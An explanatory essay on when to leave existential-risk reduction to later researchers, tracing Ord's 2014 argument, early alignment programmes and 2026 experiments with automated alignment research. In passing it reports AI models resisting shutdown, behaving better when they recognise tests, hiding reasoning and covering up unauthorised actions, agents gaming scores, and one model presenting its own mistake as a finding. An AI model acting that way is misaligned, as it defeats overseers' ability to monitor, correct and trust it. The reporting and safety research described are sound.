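# When to leave risk-reduction work to later, better-equipped people

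## What does it mean to leave risk reduction to later people?

People defer a problem when they decide not to work on it now because they expect someone to do the work better later. The choice comes up whenever a danger is years or decades away. People who want to reduce such a danger have limited time and money, and they cannot use what they spend on it today for nearer problems.

A researcher with one year of funding could spend it on rules for dividing up space once AI far more capable than people has made large-scale settlement possible. These rules would cover who may mine the asteroids, whether anyone may send probes to other stars without wide agreement, and how to allocate star systems. Or she could leave those questions to the people who will face them, who will have AI advisers, and spend the year on a problem that needs attention sooner.

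The rules for settling space could matter a great deal. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, each with around 100 billion stars, and argue that the first settlers of a star system might be able to hold it indefinitely. The research organisation Forethought has already published *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), on how to keep order among settled galaxies when news of an attack may take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author (2026), in *Which questions can't we punt?*, favour leaving most such questions for later, because they expect space settlement to come up only when people can draw on far more AI advice. The essay *Carving up the future* gives a reason for starting now. Columbus returned from his first voyage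 in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the Americas between them, with no maps and only the accounts of that one voyage. If governments decide the future of space in the same hurry, they will use whatever principles somebody has already written down.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Human extinction would qualify, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability once AI does most AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to do research would probably produce a century of technological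 progress in less than ten years. "Later actors" are whoever could do the work later, including our future selves, other people, and AI systems working for either.

### Moving one's own resources, and leaving a problem to others

People use the word "deferral" for two different decisions. An actor can stay committed to a problem but spend its own money or labour on it later, or it can leave the problem to others and work on something else now. People often use arguments for one of these decisions to support the other.

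Suppose a foundation has $10 million for AI safety. It can spend the money this year, or invest it and spend the proceeds in 2050. At a real return of 3% a year, it would then have about twice as much. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, uses similar figures, with a return of a few percent a year buying twice as much labour two or three decades later. Waiting is therefore better if a given amount of research in 2050 will achieve more than half of what the same amount achieves today, assuming research costs no more by then. The foundation has to compare how productive research would be at the two dates, which depends on how well researchers understand the danger, what tools they have, and whether the disaster has already happened.

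The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, studied whether funders of work on the safety of AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) should spend now or later. The full title of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* includes a tentative answer, that "we should probably be spending more now". Funding connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, had grown by an estimated 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. A funder that expects such growth to continue has one reason to spend early, since its own money makes up a larger share of the total now than it will later.

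By contrast, the researcher who stops working on rules for space to work on pandemics saves nothing for later, because she can't get that year back when the rules for space are needed. Whether she chose well depends on how much work other people will do on space before then, since a year of work usually raises the chance of a solution more when it is added to ten other years than when it is added to a thousand. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to speed up the search for new drugs dramatically, even an excellent chemist searching by hand for an important drug today makes a difference only to the years before that AI arrives.

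The same forecast can be a reason to work on a danger sooner or to leave it to later people, depending on whether someone has already committed to that danger. Suppose ten people work on a danger now, everyone expects a thousand to be working on it in twenty years, and nobody knows when it will arrive. Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) argues that in such a situation people should prefer to work earlier, other things equal. If the danger comes soon, only the ten will have worked on it, and an eleventh would have made a large difference. Somebody committed to this danger therefore has a reason to bring work forward. Somebody choosing between dangers can read the same forecast as a reason to leave the distant version of this one to the thousand. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Timing of existential risk mitigation* makes the general point that only people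 alive now can act on near-term risks, whereas others can address future risks later.

Many real plans mix the two. If the researcher intends to return to space law in ten years, with better tools, she is relying on her own later productivity, on other people to look after the subject in the meantime, and on still wanting to return.

### Neglect, discounting and wealth

Someone who defers work on a risk has a view about who will do it, when, and why they will do it better, and that view can turn out to be wrong. Neglect involves no such forecast, though it looks the same from the outside because in both cases nobody is working on the problem. A government that has no policy on asteroid mining because no minister has ever thought about it has not deferred the question. One practical test for deferral is whether the people deciding can name an event that would make them take the problem up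 again, such as the start of negotiations on a new space treaty. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author add that it often makes sense to do a quick first analysis even of a question one means to postpone, partly in case the decision to postpone it was mistaken.

A person can value future lives as much as present ones and still defer risk reduction, if they expect later work to prevent more deaths. Some economic analyses instead discount future welfare by a fixed percentage a year, so that a death in 2100 counts for less than a death today. A decision to defer should, however, discount distant benefits for the chance that they never come. Cotton-Barratt points out that people may not survive to face the later risks, and that unforeseen events may ruin long preparations. Both possibilities lower the expected value of work that would help only people in the distant future, even if those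 people matter as much as people today.

Deferral is often confused with the argument, familiar from climate policy, that our descendants should pay because they will be richer and can better afford it. That argument is about who should bear a cost, and it could be sound even if our descendants were no better at the work than we are. Wealth matters to deferral less directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that societies invest more in safety as incomes rise, and give theoretical reasons to expect the share of wealth spent on safety to rise too. If they are right, a richer world will do more of the work, which strengthens the case for leaving some of it to later people, provided the world becomes richer before the danger arrives.

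### What kind of work people defer

Most of the debate concerns object-level work, meaning work on a specific risk itself. Looking for ways to make a self-improving AI safe is object-level work, and so is drafting a rule on who may claim an asteroid. Ord contrasts it with three other uses of labour:

- Course setting is working out which direction a whole effort should take, and moving it there. An example is finding out whether a movement that trains specialists for one risk should be training generalists.
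- Self-improvement is anything that makes a lasting difference to what a person or organisation can do and needs little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or better management.
- Growth is work that increases the labour available later, for instance by investing money or recruiting people who will go on to recruit others.

Ord thinks that these three kinds of work suit the early years and that object-level work mostly suits the later ones, because the details of a distant danger are hard to see early on. On this view, the researcher who leaves the rules for space to later people can still contribute to the subject. She could study when the question is likely to arise, learn space law, or interest a few lawyers in it.

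The boundary depends partly on why someone does the work. Ord accepts that some early object-level research is worthwhile, but he values it for how it helps the other three kinds of work. It can show whether a risk is credible, give the subject academic standing, or give a young movement something concrete to raise money for. Cotton-Barratt also values the direct results of such research when a danger might arrive within a few years, because it could be the only research anyone completes in time.

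### The three claims behind deferral

The case for leaving risk reduction to later people depends on the claims that they will understand the danger better, have better tools, and act in time.

The oldest of these arguments is that later people will see a risk more clearly. Ord calls the underlying problem nearsightedness. Once asteroid mining is a business, the people writing its rules will know which companies and resources are in dispute, while anyone writing them today has to guess.

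Better tools can include a larger body of earlier research to build on, but in recent writing the term mainly means AI. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author want today's researchers to concentrate on the period before AI greatly increases capacity for AI strategy research. For concreteness, they end that period a month or two after this capacity reaches 100 times its present level. Their "eyeballed" guess is that this is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

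For the claim about timely action to hold, somebody has to want to do the work, have access to the tools, and finish before others make the decision the work was meant to inform. Ord mentions one way this could go wrong. The intelligence explosion might take place inside a particular laboratory that does not do this kind of research.

Any of the three claims can be true while another is false. The geographers of 1550 knew far more about the Americas than the negotiators of 1494, but by then the negotiators had already drawn their line. A foundation that postpones its own spending until 2050 relies mainly on understanding the problem better and having better tools by then. It also needs the danger not to arrive sooner and its own commitment to last. The researcher who leaves space law to others relies mainly on those others acting in time, and they needn't be much more capable than she is.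 If a thousand people no cleverer or better equipped than she is will work on it before anyone needs it, her year of work still adds little. Even strong evidence of rapid progress in AI therefore cannot settle her question, because it bears on what later people could do, and she also needs to know what they will do about this particular problem.

### The debate since 2014

In July 2014 Ord advised more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, with more of the object-level research to follow in later decades. A survey of 174 experts at the time gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and the leading researchers among them said 2050, which put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt replied in 2015 that the field might be investing too little in the less likely case of AI arriving within twenty years. *Space governance*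 (Moorhouse, 2022), a survey of that field, acknowledges that AI developments might supersede early work. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse examined a broader view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that humanity need only align it and can then use it to solve everything else. They accepted this for some problems but not others. In 2026 Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author argued that researchers should start by assuming that a question about the later stages of AI can wait, and take it up only if they have an active reason to think it timely. Ord answered that the prospect of later AI work should be one factor in choosing a topic, not a filter. Forethought is interested both in working on such questions now and in having AI do the work later. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* reports that Forethought is actively working on space governance and is also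 "very interested" in automating macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale questions matter most for the long-term future. Meanwhile, the expected dates have moved. The decade that Ord had wanted to weight towards preparation ended in 2024, and in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, he considers transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, likely to be a decade away.

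## Why can work done long before a danger lose most of its value?

People who work on a danger decades before it arrives have to guess what it will look like, and a bad guess wastes much of their work. Ord based his 2014 case for deferral on this nearsightedness. As a danger approaches, people learn what form it will take, how likely it is and which measures might work against it, so they can aim their work better. Other things being equal, a year of research on a specific risk, unlike a year of recruiting or setting priorities, is therefore worth more the later it comes, as long as it comes before the disaster.

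His example is a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer and then finds that something else mattered more. He does not blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she put herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck", because she could have waited until she knew more.

### How early work goes to waste

She might spend the ten years on the wrong risk, because some other danger, such as an engineered pandemic, turns out to be worse. Or she might choose the right risk but work on a part of it that matters little, or tackle it in a poor way. Ord mentions that policy to regulate AI research might prove more important than technical work. Mainstream AI researchers might also have solved the same problem anyway, in which case her work only brings the solution forward by a few years.

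Later tools might also make the work easy. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $10,000 ten years later. Even a biologist who knew in 2001 which genomes would matter in 2011 would have done well to wait, because sequencing them would be so much cheaper by then.

Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He gave no calculation, but several moderate doubts multiplied together are enough to produce such a figure. The percentages in this table are invented, and each applies only if the rows above it turned out well.

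| | Research now | Research later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it addresses the right risk | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that it takes a useful approach to that risk | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that nobody else would have done it | 50% | 80% |
| Output per year of work, compared with later tools | 50% | 100% |
| All four multiplied | 6% | 65% |

On these numbers, a year of research now is worth just under a tenth of a year of research later, even though none of the doubts about early research is extreme. Later researchers make mistakes too, and ignoring those would lower the ratio to one sixteenth, which would undervalue early work.

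The result depends heavily on the inputs. If every figure for research now is 70% instead of 50%, early research is worth more than a third as much as later research. If they are all 30%, it is worth about one eightieth as much. Ord's estimate is therefore best read as a sign of how large the loss could be, and somebody slightly more confident about the future could reasonably estimate a much smaller one.

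The multiplication also assigns no value to research that misses its target. A commenter on the EA Forum crosspost of Ord's essay objected that early investigation is not wasted if researchers share it publicly, and that concrete research teaches people things they could not have learned from abstract theorising. If research keeps a fifth of its value when it addresses the wrong risk, takes a poor approach or duplicates what others would have done, the gap narrows, but early research is still worth only about 15% as much as later research.

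The same commenter argued that people who join a growing field sooner do a larger share of its total work. Another replied that early researchers take the easy problems and leave harder ones to everybody else, whose work then achieves less, so the two effects should cancel out. The second commenter made an exception for fields where the amount of later work depends on how much people have already done, but doubted that AI safety was one. In such a field, if a good paper brings in five new researchers, its author has added their work to the field as well as her own.

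### The estimate at a shorter distance

In 2014, Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He called that "a long time", and the commenter who defended early research asked, "Is it really?" The expected wait has since shortened for almost everyone. *Monday AI Radar 18*, a newsletter, reports that Ord's 80% range for transformative AI now runs from 3 to 100 years. In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay setting out his current view, Ord quotes forecasts from both ends of the debate. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ord's example of someone with long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That is 19 years from now, less than the 25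 years at the low end of Ord's 2014 range.

Being closer to the danger improves some rows of the table and not others. Someone choosing a project in 2026 has much better evidence that AI is a serious risk than she would have had in 2014. She can also test her ideas on working systems that resemble the ones she worries about. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July 2026, reports that Ord agrees that work aimed at an early arrival of AI has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

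But she can't be any surer that her work is needed. Many more people work on AI safety than in 2014, so someone else is more likely to do any given project if she doesn't. Research tools are also improving quickly, so the same work could take much less effort after even a short wait.

Suppose her chance of picking the right risk is now 90%, the same as a later researcher's, and her chance of a useful approach is 70%, while the other two figures stay at 50%. Her year of work is then worth about a quarter of a later one. Most of the remaining loss comes from duplication and poor tools, with little from nearsightedness. People who still cite Ord's one-tenth for AI safety therefore need a different argument from his, based on how much research others will do and how good the tools will become. They also have to assume that the later work can be done before transformative AI arrives. If Ord's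 80% range leaves equal chances at either end, he gives a one in ten chance that it arrives within three years.

### Theories of agents and of human values

Ord's essay is now twelve years old, and several research programmes that began around the same time have run long enough to allow a rough check of his argument.

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit, published a technical research agenda that later became known as "agent foundations". Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who wrote it, thought nobody could build a reliably aligned superintelligence without first settling some basic theoretical questions. They asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it should handle uncertainty about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They hoped to understand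 such problems in principle, ignoring limits on computing power, before anyone had to solve them in a real machine.

The best-known result came in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm called a logical inductor. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, much as prices in a betting market improve when traders exploit each other's errors. The theory is admired, but the algorithm is far too slow to run on any real problem. Meanwhile, AI companies built their most capable systems by training large neural networks on text, without writing down a theory of how an agent should reason. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research.

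Researchers did keep some of the concepts. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein and two co-authors used "corrigibility" to mean an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They examined a simple design for corrigibility and found that it did not do everything they wanted. Ten years later people could study the question by experiment. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which mentions the team's work on why some real models resist shutdown.

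By Ord's reckoning, these researchers chose the right risk but, so far, mostly the wrong approach, because they had to guess what kind of machine would be dangerous. Their defenders can reply that the theory was meant for superintelligent systems, which nobody has built yet. And MIRI changed course because it had concluded that alignment research of any kind was very unlikely to succeed in time, not because it had decided the theory was mistaken.

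In a related programme called value learning, researchers looked for ways to have a machine work out what people want instead of following a goal someone typed in. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley formalised this in 2016 as a game between a human and a robot. Both score points according to what the human values, but only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from what the human does. In a follow-up, they showed that a robot unsure of the human's goals can have a reason to let the human switch it off, because the human's decision to do so is evidence that the robot was about to make a mistake.

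Language models then learned a great deal about human values from ordinary text, without playing any such game. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), judges most current language models "pretty well aligned". He illustrates this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what somebody would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If Hubinger had to choose between the coherent extrapolated volition of the model Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human, he would find it a close call and would probably pick Claude's.

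This is one researcher's opinion of his own company's model, and he remains very worried about future systems. But if he is even roughly right, a problem that people were working on directly in 2016 became easier as a by-product of commercial research, which is one way Ord expected early work to lose its value. Yudkowsky has disputed this reading. He says he always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is getting it to act on them.

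### Learning from human feedback

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted to teach a machine goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a network to predict those choices, then trained the robot to score well by that network's predictions. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

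OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and other companies adopted the method for their own chatbots. Newer techniques have since replaced parts of it. In December 2022, Anthropic showed that an AI model could take over much of the judging from people. Researchers also found that models trained on human approval learn to tell people what they want to hear.

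Of the early programmes, this one is the clearest evidence against Ord's timetable, which favoured preparation in the first ten years. If the 2017 team had followed that advice strictly, they might have spent those years recruiting. Instead they did specific technical research that companies were using on a very large scale within six years.

This example counts less against the reasoning behind Ord's timetable. Christiano and his colleagues were working with deep neural networks, the kind of system that later mattered, only five years before OpenAI needed their method. Under Ord's argument, research so close to its use should do well. He was wrong about how soon the useful period would begin, as were most of the experts in the survey he cited.

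It is unclear whether the method made the world safer. It made chatbots easier to control and less likely to give offensive or dangerous answers. But it also made them much better products, and some critics think this sped up the race to build more powerful AI.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a neural network arrives at its output by studying its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues wrote that they hoped to reverse engineer language models, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). If that worked, it could explain existing safety problems and perhaps help people anticipate the problems of powerful models that nobody had built yet. According to Wiblin, the field grew from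 a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

Much of their effort went into sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each item will have a single clear meaning. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them. The team expected detectors built from these items to work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at helping to remove knowledge from models, and they never reproduced the original activations closely enough for the team to count the result as reverse engineering. They were good at revealing unexpected things, such as a goal that researchers had hidden in a model, but the team decided that this did not justify the field's level of investment and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

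The team's main example of useful work is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to zero because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's activations associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found this pattern by comparing activations on just two prompts, and it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which many people had spent years developing.

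Nobody could have run that experiment in 2021, because no model then showed the behaviour clearly enough to study. Google DeepMind's team thinks that when today's models offer only very limited ways to test an idea, it is usually best to wait for more capable ones. It also argues that research progresses faster when researchers can check it against results, and that this would be true even if human-level AI were 20 years away. Ord's argument is about people who do not yet know which problem to work on. The team adds that even people with the right problem can work for years without noticing that they are getting nowhere, if they have no system to test their ideas on. The team says it learned little in its first six months of work on sparse autoencoders about whether they would do what it had hoped.

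Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, Jack Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who only read a model's output can miss more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company also needs people who can find out why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

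These are problems of 2025 and 2026, and researchers could hardly have planned for them in detail five years earlier. The newest tools also depend on newer models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description, training the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Nobody could have built this tool in 2019, because the language models of that time could not have written useful descriptions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped the researchers find cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly has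 become more urgent.

The early years still had value. Google DeepMind's team says that the skills, tools and research taste people gained while pursuing the grand aim carried over well to the new work, and that the Sonnet 4.5 project suited interpretability researchers best. Ord would count this as self-improvement and growth, two of the things he wanted from early work. But the programme's founders wanted to understand neural networks, not to train staff, and they might have trained people with fewer resources if training had been the aim.

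Researchers are also still revising their view of which early choices were mistakes. Many had turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. In the openly available models they studied, single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than purpose-built classifiers. Single neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. If this holds for the largest models, the field spent several years working around a problem that was smaller than it looked. Google DeepMind's team also does not rule out that full reverse engineering would succeed with more time and money.

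### What would have happened anyway

William MacAskill took part in the seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013. The book came out in the same month as Ord's essay and argued that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals could end human control of the future. MacAskill told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had found the seminars frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky" and had not expected them to have much effect. He now thinks he was wrong. He says the ideas became "enormously influential" and that most people who discuss them do not know where they came from.

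Ord could accept all of this, because Bostrom's book was largely about which danger to worry about and why, and Ord wanted more work of that kind early on. MacAskill's memory is better evidence against the cruder view that people should leave all work on a distant danger to later. He also uses it to justify his own research on other challenges that advanced AI might bring.

Influence can also have unwanted effects. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book in August 2014, Sam Altman did so in February 2015, and both helped found OpenAI that December. People in AI safety still disagree about whether OpenAI has made the world safer, so if the book helped lead to its founding, it could have either reduced or increased the risk.

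Valuing any of this work requires knowing what would have happened without it. That is hard even for learning from human feedback, which looks like a clear success. Riad Akrour and colleagues had trained machines on human comparisons several years before 2017, and Christiano's team acknowledged following the same basic approach in its 2017 paper. If another group would have made the method work with large neural networks by 2019, the paper brought it forward by two years, and OpenAI would still have had it in time for ChatGPT. If nobody else would have managed it until 2025, the paper changed a great deal. The history of the field does not settle which is closer to the truth.

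The value of the failures is just as hard to estimate. Google DeepMind's team doubts that it could have confidently dropped sparse autoencoders without trying them on practical tasks, so its year of work was useful partly because it showed that others should invest less in them. The people who worked on agent foundations might otherwise have gone into research on neural networks, or left AI safety altogether. The four programmes are also not a fair sample, because people remember them for growing large or having famous advocates. A fair sample would include the projects that two people abandoned after a year.

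Ord's one-tenth figure compares the same work at two dates, and nobody has made that comparison. The closest substitute would be to repeat an early project today and measure how much work it takes. A student with free software could probably reproduce the 2017 backflip in a few days, which suggests that going early took the original team a lot of extra work. But some of that software exists because of the 2017 paper, so the ease of repeating the project today is poor evidence that the team could have waited.

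## How much better equipped are later researchers likely to be?

In 2026, several groups measured how much AI research and safety research AI systems can do on their own. When a computer could score each attempt, AI agents found better methods than experienced people did, at a small fraction of the cost. They did much worse when somebody had to judge the result or choose what to study. The case for deferring a problem because later researchers will have better tools therefore depends on which kind of problem it is.

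### A weak model teaching a strong one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on an alignment problem with very little human direction. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a capable model with supervision only from a less capable one. It is a small-scale version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

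In the main task, the strong model had to learn which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Its teacher, a model about an eighth of its size, labelled the training examples and got many of them wrong. Ideally, the student learns to predict people's preferences without copying the teacher's mistakes.

The score, "performance gap recovered", uses three accuracies: the teacher's, the student's after learning from that teacher, and the student's after learning from correct labels, which is the ceiling.

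performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 65%, and the ceiling, which is what the student would reach with correct labels, is 80%. The student has recovered 5 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its score is 0.25. A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

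Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and posting their findings on a shared forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of work between them, at a cost of about $18,000.

This comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. They started with the researchers' code for the older methods, and they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The scores came from the test data, so some of the gain may have come from keeping methods that happened to suit those data. Some agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

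Performance on other tasks is therefore better evidence of what the agents had discovered. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking answers to mathematics problems. On checking computer code it scored 0.47, still twice the human-tuned methods' score. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

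The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that they applied the method too crudely, and they tried only one. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. The move from 0.23 to 0.97 is strong evidence that AI can quickly find a method that works in a given setting, but much weaker evidence that it can find methods that work everywhere.

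The researchers still helped a little by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as looking at the model's internals or reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the human-tuned methods. The agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

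### Ten alignment failures

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These included deception, power seeking, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and answering disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score, and tried again. The score combined three to five public tests of the same failure and measured how far the method had moved the model from its original result toward a perfect one. A method that failed to improve the result on even one test scored zero. The researchers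 also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods closed between 26% of the distance (for giving in to users) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a goal). For each of the ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when another AI system probed the models in longer conversations. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment gave, probably in part because the agents had to improve on several tests at once. When Chen and colleagues let them optimise for only one test, the results did not generalise.

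To compare the agents with people, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

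However, the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the tests and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had almost nothing to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas. Their result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The experiment does measure well how much it costs to keep trying. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so a team can afford to have agents try things that nobody would pay a person to try.

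The team also tested the agents on a model closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received only a little of Anthropic's alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same ten failures that the score measured, whereas Anthropic's training also has to deal with everything else a user might encounter.

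### Choosing experiments and doing whole jobs

In both experiments, people had chosen the problem and built the tests. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured another part of a researcher's job, which is deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. They wrote eight AI research tasks in which the person or model being tested described experiments in words and the same AI programmer always carried them out. Each person or model had 40 hours of computing time on one chip.

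The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123, so a funder could buy about 32 model runs for the price of one expert run.

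Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models are quickly getting better at reaching an expert's result efficiently, and more slowly at going beyond it. On these trends, waiting a year looks very valuable if the goal is to do known kinds of research more efficiently, but much less valuable if the problem needs better answers than experts can now produce.

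The models also had weaknesses that would matter more outside a benchmark. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent something new.

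Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder test of originality. They asked recent models to discover a training technique as useful as one that people had just invented and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best AI attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is only one technique, but the task had a clear score, which is evidently not enough when the solution requires a new idea.

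Epoch AI ran a less artificial test, giving models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for an employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was studying could produce, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

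*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

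A score of 82% may overstate how much of the work is done. Hong and colleagues point out that the missing requirements may be the hard ones, and that a person still has to find and fix every mistake. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try. Later researchers may gain their tools this way, as assistants become reliable enough to take over one task after another. Until then, an assistant that is right four times out of five can save less time than expected.

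OpenAI's agents also perform unevenly, according to the company's own figures. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

### Why problems with a clear score come first

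Wen and colleagues call a problem "outcome-gradable" if a measurement can show whether an attempt succeeded. They conclude that automating research on such problems is already practical. The agents in both alignment experiments made most of their progress by trying many things and keeping what worked, which requires an easy way to tell what worked. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for poor research taste, the sense of which ideas are promising. That can only happen if there is a way to pick out the good ideas afterwards.

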